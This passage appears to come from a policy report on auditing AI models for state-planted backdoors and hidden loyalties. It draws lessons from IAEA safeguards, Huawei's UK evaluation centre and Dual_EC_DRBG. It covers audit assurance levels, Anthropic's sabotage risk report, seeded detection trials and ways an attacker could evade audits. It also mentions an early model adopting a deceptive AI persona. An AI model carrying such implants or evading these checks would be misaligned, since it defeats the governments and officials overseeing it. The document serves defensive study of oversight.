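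So the broader conclusion is worded as a positive assurance, although the evidence behind it is that a thorough search found nothing suspicious. *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (Hiroshima Report, 2024) even defines it as a finding of "no indication". The agency makes up for some of this gap by refusing the conclusion to many states that it does not accuse of anything. IAEA figures for 2024, when inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field verifications, show how its conclusions varied across the 190 states under safeguards:

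| States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|
| 75 with a comprehensive agreement and the protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 61 with both, where the agency had not finished its evaluation | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| 31 with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| 8 with narrower agreements, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn them as its agreement allowed |
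| 15 with an outdated agreement for small quantities | Nothing |

The IAEA says that it can give credible assurance about undeclared material only where a state has accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. Even then, the state has to earn the broader conclusion again every year. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records that one state that had previously received it did not receive it for 2019. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because the war had prevented inspectors from verifying some of the country's declared material, although the agency had found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

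Iran shows how quickly earlier knowledge can lose its value. After the military attacks of June 2025, inspectors had no access to the damaged facilities for almost a year. The IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of that uranium was enriched to 60%, the level the agency had previously reported, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency did not claim that Iran had diverted any of it. According to a later IAEA (2026) report, the agency had warned Iran in January that without access and information it would be unable to conclude that none had been diverted.

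Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The board must first give the state a chance to reassure it. A state therefore cannot protect itself by shutting inspectors out and challenging them to prove diversion. The authority's members could adopt the same rule for a developer that withholds training data from auditors.

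It is harder to say whether the protocol has deterred anyone. No state is publicly known to have run a nuclear weapons programme while it held the broader conclusion. But states with nothing to hide are the most likely to accept the protocol and cooperate for years, so the good record may reflect which states take part. Syria, for example, had no protocol in force in 2007, when Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

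Counting declared material has exposed at least one cheat. North Korea told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. It then obstructed inspections, eventually left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Counting is also inexact. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the total to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, says that discrepancies at such plants have gone unresolved for years or decades because the agency is reluctant to call them violations. Better measurement would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not make the agency more willing to call a discrepancy a violation.

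### Huawei's source code

Britain allowed Huawei to supply equipment for its telephone and broadband networks, but worried that China might use the equipment to spy on the networks or shut them down. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They could examine Huawei's source code. From 2014 an oversight board monitored the centre. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired this board, with a Huawei executive as his deputy.

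In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance". Nobody had announced finding a backdoor in between. The board became less confident because the centre had learned more about how Huawei made its software.

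In 2018, the centre's 38 staff completed evaluations of 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* lists basic mistakes among them, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, and says some serious flaws found in earlier versions remained in newer ones. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan.

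The number of reported vulnerabilities rose significantly in 2019. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the NCSC attributed this to the centre's growing skill and to some particularly badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse. Some flaws in broadband equipment were so serious that operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei repaired them but introduced another major flaw in the process.

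The board's other difficulty was that the centre could not be sure it was examining the right software. Network equipment runs a binary, the machine-executable form that a build process produces from source code. An engineer who reads clean source code learns little about the equipment if its binary came from different code. The centre therefore tried to build each product itself and compare the result with Huawei's version, a test known as binary equivalence.

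The centre tried to match the code it had inspected to the code running in British networks for four products, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work at any useful scale. Machines still contained files from previous builds, and some tools gave different results each time. After more than eight years of inspections, the board still could not be confident that the inspected code and the running code were the same. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match was a separate project and not a routine result of Huawei's process.

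In both years, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. This judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, and does not show that there were no others. A deliberate flaw would also be hard to recognise among hundreds of careless mistakes. China might not have needed to plant one, since anyone who discovered an accidental flaw and had sufficient access could exploit it. The NCSC knew of no case of anyone exploiting the reported vulnerabilities in Britain.

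Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether the centre deterred it from ordering a backdoor. The inspectors found none, but this would be expected if the centre had deterred China, if China had never intended to plant one, or if the inspectors had missed it. The centre did change how Britain managed the equipment it already had. Operators knew where many of the weaknesses were and could limit access to them, and the board said that even its limited assurance depended on this knowledge.

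In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027.

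The oversight board had no input into the 2020 policy decisions. The government said it was banning Huawei's equipment because it expected to lose its ability to inspect the company's products adequately, and it did not cite a hidden backdoor. Britain could act on this while other suppliers existed, but it still gave operators more than seven years to replace the equipment.

The centre reported harsh findings even though Huawei owned it, whereas auditors in Gujarat were lenient towards the plants that chose them. The British government controlled the staff's clearances and approved the list of products to examine, and Huawei, the operators and the NCSC received the results at the same time. An authority that had to let a developer host its auditors could insist on similar terms.

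### A standard that spread the risk

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four approved ways of generating them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had promoted one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever designed it could have kept a secret that made its output predictable, but NIST left it in the standard.

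In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested the agency had inserted a backdoor into a NIST standard for random number generators. NIST advised people to stop using the generator that autumn, according to a timeline that John Kelsey of NIST presented at a conference (Kelsey, 2015), and formally removed it from the standard in 2015. The NSA has never confirmed that it planted a backdoor, and nobody outside the agency has shown that it kept the secret number needed to use one.

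NIST's advisory committee drew on a panel of outside experts for its review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014). According to NIST, the experts found procedural weaknesses that had led to the generator's inclusion "despite known community concerns with its security". Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that NIST had too little in-house expertise in some areas and trusted the NSA too much. American law requires NIST to seek the NSA's advice, and the committee did not ask it to stop, but said that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted" (quoted in The Register, 2014).

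NIST's approval spread the generator much more widely than the NSA's recommendation alone could have. NIST sets security standards for American government systems outside national security, and companies in the United States and abroad widely adopt them. A manufacturer that wanted to sell encryption products to the government also had to have them tested by a laboratory, which checked whether they followed an approved method correctly. A product that faithfully reproduced the suspect generator could therefore be certified whether or not the generator itself was safe.

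RSA, an American security company, made the generator the default in a widely used software toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included this choice. RSA denied ever entering into a contract with the intention of weakening its products. A customer using the toolkit might never have heard of the generator, and would have been relying on RSA, which relied on NIST, which had relied on the NSA. The generator had therefore been approved several times with very little independent checking.

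People other than its suspected author could also use the weakness. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer of network equipment, disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that someone had broken in around 2012 and replaced a single constant in Juniper's version of the generator, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper had chosen its own constant instead of the one in the standard, which might have protected customers from the NSA but not from an intruder who could replace it.

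The approval process could not deter the NSA, because the NSA was advising NIST, the body that should have caught the suspected tampering. Publication seems to have worked eventually. Because the generator's design was public, outsiders found the danger about a year after NIST approved it. But NIST acted on their warning only after six more years and a leak of secret documents.

### Where the comparison with AI models holds and where it breaks

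The IAEA's findings about Iraq were accurate for the material its inspectors had counted, and an audit that tested the authority's model on 10,000 files would be accurate for those files. The danger in both cases is extending the finding to what nobody checked. The inspectors responded by asking for more access and searching for signs of undeclared activity. Auditors can also ask for access to more than the model's answers.

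Nuclear accounting works because removed material is missing from the total. Planting a secret loyalty in a model doesn't change its number of weights, so there is no shortfall to measure. There is also no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium below which a theft matters much less, because editing a few neurons can be enough to plant a hidden command. The authority can count things such as approved copies of the weights, but these counts cannot show what the model has learned.

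Auditors of an AI model would have one advantage over Huawei's inspectors, because they can examine the same file of weights that the authority uses. If the operator is honest about which file it runs, comparing two hashes quickly confirms that the files match. The Banbury centre struggled for years to establish the same thing for Huawei's software. Converting the weights to a more compact format would change the hash, though. The earlier step, from training data to weights, is harder to check than Huawei's build process, because engineers can in principle clean up a build process until it gives the same binary every time, but training is not repeatable in this way.

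Inspecting a model is also different from reading source code. When the Banbury staff found a default password, they could point to the code responsible, explain what it did and ask Huawei to change it. An objective in a model is spread across numbers that no programmer wrote, and even with interpretability tools, auditors cannot read through the weights and report that they contain no loyalty. Even for Huawei's software, which inspectors could read, the board would give only limited assurance because the code was so large and untidy.

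The IAEA does not have to prove the purpose of missing material, but that rule would be harder to apply to AI. A model can easily acquire strange preferences by accident, whereas plutonium seldom leaves a store that way. If the authority treated every unexplained behaviour as a violation, it would punish many careless developers and give them a reason to hide faults that they now report.

Dual_EC_DRBG is the closest of these cases to an implant, because its suspected author got a trusted institution to distribute the weakness. If many governments built their systems on one approved base model, an implant in that model could likewise reach all of them, and the model's certificate would discourage each from checking for itself. However, NIST had published the design of Dual_EC_DRBG, so two outsiders could examine it without permission. The authority would probably keep the model's weights secret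 to stop states from practising on them, and then nobody else could discover what its chosen auditors had missed.

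## How audits can be reported and used without claiming too much

The authority wants foreign governments to fear its audits, but it does not want its own officials to rely on them too heavily. It can pursue both aims through the wording of its audit reports and the rules on what a clean result permits. Each arrangement has drawbacks, and a state could exploit some of these arrangements.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

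Accountants already have terms for different degrees of confidence. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international auditing board's standard for checks on anything other than past financial accounts, distinguishes two. Both depend on "engagement risk", the risk that an auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information contains a serious misstatement. In a model audit, this is the chance that the auditor gives a clean result to a model that has an implant.

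For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the matter itself. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a serious misstatement. ISCA, the professional body for accountants in Singapore, quotes the usual wording from reviews of company accounts, which is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are not fairly presented.

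That wording suits a clean model audit because it describes the search without claiming anything about what the model contains. Reasonable assurance would require the auditors to show that they rarely miss an implant, and nobody has measured this for an attacker who knows their methods. If auditors cannot reach the level of assurance they were hired to give, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the IAASB requires them to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. The authority's auditors could do the same if a developer refused to hand over its training data.

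The cautious wording is weak because it reads the same after two days of work as after a year. The IAASB asks only that limited assurance raise the reader's confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", and leaves the rest to the auditor's judgement. Neither limited assurance nor the higher grade, reasonable assurance, comes with a number. An official who reads that nothing came to the auditors' attention can't tell whether they would have found 10% of implants or 60%.

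### Four levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what auditors can see and how much they take on trust. The costs below are the paper's very uncertain estimates, and the last column gives its view as of January 2026.

| Level | Access | What the auditors take on trust | Cost | When achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
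| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data, monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
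| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records throughout, hardware tests, inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authority would want the top level, AAL-4, which the paper calls "treaty-grade" and recommends for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors at that level assume that a rich and determined opponent will use every opportunity to cheat. But when the paper appeared, it judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult, and its dates for reaching both assume that large investments begin soon. One obstacle is that auditors would have to be sure that nobody had left anything out, and a person can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

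Even a working AAL-4 audit would not establish that a model is free of implants. The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for the audited company to deceive its auditors, whereas the authority's developer may be honest and have been deceived itself. Tamper-evident records would make it much harder for the member state's insider to swap the weights unnoticed, but they would show poisoned public text as ordinary training data. An audit report therefore needs to give the detection rate as well as the level.

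*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that an audit can be right about the system it examined but wrong about the company, because a developer runs many versions of its models and the auditors may see the best-behaved one. The authority could make this mistake by having its full-sized model audited and then using a smaller, cheaper version for routine files. At AAL-2 and above, auditors are supposed to check that the model they tested is the one in use.

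### Anthropic's pilot risk report

A company can also treat an audit as one piece of evidence in a longer argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might undermine its developer or users. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing level of risk, without claiming that it met a target set in advance.

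They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The full report, by Anthropic (2025), rests this on three claims about the model:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

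The alignment audit mainly supports the last claim. It used well over a dozen testing techniques and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model and its earlier versions, but no significant interpretability work. Anthropic expected that the audit had missed or misdescribed significant traits, and gave no figure for the overall risk because its staff could not agree on one. If the audit was wrong about the model's goals, the model's clumsiness and the company's monitoring would still offer some protection.

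The report leaves out threats in which people intentionally cause harm. A government therefore cannot cite it as evidence that no state has tampered with Opus 4, even though the audit looked for hidden goals.

Anthropic also lists circumstances that would call the conclusion into doubt. These include further fine-tuning beyond a small patch and a study showing that a model of similar ability can evade the full set of audit methods. They also include credible news that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on a language model so heavily that the model could influence high-stakes decisions. By that standard, the authority would have to reopen a clean audit result as soon as it let its model close cases.

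METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found the audit less convincing than Anthropic did. Anthropic had been partly reassured by earlier trials in which its methods uncovered planted behaviours. METR replied that those behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch something rare or sophisticated. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how much the model's awareness of being tested could have distorted the results. An internal review team at Anthropic also accepted the risk level but questioned parts of the argument.

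Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised the report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees, but had managed to speak to only one by the time it published. This much checking may be enough to catch an honest misunderstanding inside a cooperative company, but it would do little to deter an insider working for a foreign state.

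Later reports keep the same limits. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of this kind, and again excluded intentional harm by humans. The August 2026 edition refers to two internal models, one of them reserved for use inside the company, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). An audit that covered only public products would not have examined that model.

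### What rules ask of auditors

Anthropic's own policy did not yet require the pilot report, and the law required little more. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found few substantive safety standards in existing regulation. Companies generally had to have a safety and security policy, but only some jurisdictions required it to be detailed. The paper lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act among the relevant laws. Outside assessors mostly worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and companies sometimes did not disclose their names.

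AEF-1 is a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their identity, the scope of their work, limits on their access, restrictions on what they may publish and any conflicts of interest. These disclosures would help a reader judge a clean result, but an evaluator could fully comply without looking for an implanted objective.

Implants also fit badly into the paper's categories for auditors to cover, which are misuse by malicious people, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. A planted loyalty falls between unintended behaviour and information security, because the attacker intends it and the developer does not. The team that tests behaviour might leave tampering to the security team, which might be looking mainly for theft. The authority would do better to name implants in the contract and make one lead auditor responsible for them.

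*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could repeat an audit with the same access and withdraw the accreditation of careless firms. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it. The proposal suits the authority well, although a body strong enough to discipline auditors would also be a worthwhile target for infiltration.

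### A sample statement for the authority

The authority's auditors might report a clean result as follows. All the figures are invented.

> Between 3 March and 30 May we examined version 7 of the authority's model. The annex records the fingerprint of its weights. We had the weights, the post-training data and the access logs, but not the pre-training data. We also tested the model on 10,000 files drawn at random from last year's work. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the model contains an implant. This is limited assurance, not a finding that the model is free of implants. Our random tests cannot exclude an implant that acts on fewer than 3 files in 10,000. In blind trials this year, outside teams planted 20 fixed-trigger backdoors and 20 narrow loyalties in copies of the model. We found 18 of the backdoors and 6 of the loyalties, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean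 copies. We do not know how often we would find an implant built by someone who had studied our methods. This statement lapses on 30 November, or earlier if anyone changes the weights or gives the model any task beyond flagging sites for human inspectors.

Detecting 18 out of 20 backdoors in a trial supports, at 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 72% for backdoors like those tested. Detecting 6 out of 20 loyalties supports a rate of at least 14% for loyalties. A combined figure of 60% would hide the weaker result, so it is better to report the two separately.

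A minister can still quote the second paragraph and leave out the rest. The authority could require anyone who cites the statement in a formal proposal to attach all of it, so that the officials who vote would at least have the figures. Some of them may then ask why they paid for an audit with so many reservations. A fair answer would be that the audit found most of the backdoors, and that the authority's rules should account for the loyalties it would miss.

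### Whether to publish the detection rates

Those figures also help an attacker. A state that reads the statement will plant a loyalty instead of a backdoor. A state deterred only by not knowing the detection rate may also go ahead once it learns that the rate is low.

Secrecy, however, mainly hides the rate from the people who need it. A state with an insider among the auditors will learn it, while the officials deciding on the model's powers will have only the auditors' reputation to go by. Publishing only good results would not solve this either, because foreign governments would soon work out that the authority's silence meant a bad result.

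There is a strong case for publishing overall detection rates, but a weak one for publishing details. Published research already suggests that black-box auditors struggle to detect narrow loyalties, so a state would learn little from hearing that auditors caught 6 of 20 models, but a great deal from a description of the 14 that passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to a company's board, and in some cases its regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Similarly, METR read the redacted passages of Anthropic's pilot report and said publicly that the redactions were justified.

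The authority would have to change this scheme, because the governments on its board include the suspects. It could give all members the rates for each type of implant and show the details only to a small panel that oversees the trials. Members without a seat on the panel would have to trust it.

### Trials with capable attackers

Rates like these mean little if the authority's own staff insert the implants. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the American government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. The authority could ask agencies from rival member states to insert implants in separate copies of its model, and mix those copies with clean ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million. At that price, a trial with 40 doctored copies and 20 clean ones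 would cost $60 million, though auditing near-identical copies should be cheaper.

An intelligence agency will not show its best technique to its rivals, so the measured detection rate will probably be too high. The agencies would also learn how to evade audits by seeing which of their implants passed. The authority could withhold those results, but then the agencies could not use them to improve their attacks, and the trials would become easier for auditors over time.

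The test material can cause harm if models are trained on it. Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research had entered the training data. Researchers now often mark such material with "canary strings", unusual sequences of characters that let developers find it and exclude it from training. The authority could do the same, but this works only if developers filter their data for the strings.

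### Expiry after each update

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that certificates lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when something important changes, but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as important. Anthropic's pilot report exempted patches that used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the original fine-tuning, if Anthropic did not expect them to change the model's alignment. That exemption is sensible for accidental changes but dangerous if someone is trying to implant an objective, because an implant can require only a small change. Lamerton and Roger installed a working backdoor with 896 examples, and Zeng and colleagues needed to edit fewer than ten neurons.

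The sample statement therefore lapses after any change to the weights. If the authority updates its model every month and a full audit takes three months, no version will have a valid result while it is in use. The authority could update less often, but known faults would then stay in place longer. Or it could compare each small update with the reference weights, search the new training examples, and issue a narrower statement until the next full audit. That would give the member state's insider a reason to describe his change as an urgent repair.

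### More auditors and more suppliers

At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams examine the same company without relying on the same tools or data. If three teams each find 60% of implants and their misses are unrelated, together they find 94%. Teams chosen by rival states would also have reason to look for loyalties to one another's governments. But if each team wrongly flags 5% of clean models, at least one team will flag 14% of them. A rival might also invent a finding to discredit a model whose rulings it dislikes. The authority could guard against both by waiting until a second team reproduces a finding from the recorded inputs.

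Each team should be free to publish its own conclusion, because an agreed text would let the most cautious government delete the others' doubts. METR has made some progress towards independent publication with AI companies. Participating companies had the right to approve certain earlier evaluation reports, but not the industry-level publication in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR still describes the exercise as a pilot "not designed to provide robust accountability".

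The authority could instead buy three models from different suppliers and clear a site only if at least two of them agree. The member state would then need implants in at least two models. If each model has an independent 5% chance of containing one, the chance of this is 0.7%. Requiring all three to agree lowers it to about 0.01%.

The calculation fails if the models share a weakness. Poisoned public text could reach all three, and so could training data that one supplier generated with another's model. Dillingham and colleagues note that offices across the American government already use the same few frontier models, so the authority might struggle to find three with separate histories. Honest models will also disagree with each other. If they disagreed on 2% of a million files a year, human staff would have 20,000 extra files to read.

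### Limits on what the model may do

None of these measures tells the authority how much power to give a model that passes. The deterrence condition suggests a ceiling. If a state has no useful alternative, detection deters it as long as the value of the implant stays below

V = (K + p × aL) / (1 − p)

where p is the chance of detection in time, K the cost of the implant (10 in the earlier example) and aL the expected loss from a response (200). An implant was worth 100 to the state with the model's present powers, and a company that could readily replace its model kept an implant for two years on average. Suppose that the implant's value rises in proportion to both the model's power and the time the implant lasts. The next table shows the largest multiple of the model's present powers at which the audit still deters the state.

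| Detection rate | Implant lasts 2 years | Implant lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (lowest rate that 3 out of 3 supports) | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 86% (lowest rate that 20 out of 20 supports) | 13 | 1.3 |

An authority needs an 86% detection rate to justify giving a model that is hard to replace the same powers it could give a replaceable one at 37%. It may gain more from making its model easier to replace than from improving the audit. It could retain staff who can sort files by hand, keep another supplier's model ready, and switch its own model off for a month each year to check that the inspections continue. These measures cost money even when nothing is wrong, so a finance committee will be tempted to cut them.

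The ceiling is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. For a powerful member with a 10% chance of facing a response, the expected loss is 40 instead of 200. A 60% detection rate then supports a ceiling of only 0.85 times the present powers, even if the model is easy to replace. The authority would have to set the ceiling for the member it is least able to punish.

Members may also vote to raise the ceiling when cases pile up. They could agree beforehand that raising it requires a new seeded trial and a large majority, while a small group of members can lower it. The state with the data centre might then use the rule for lowering the ceiling to take work away from a model that was about to flag its building. To prevent this, the rules should require human inspectors to take over any case removed from the model and keep it open until they have visited the site.
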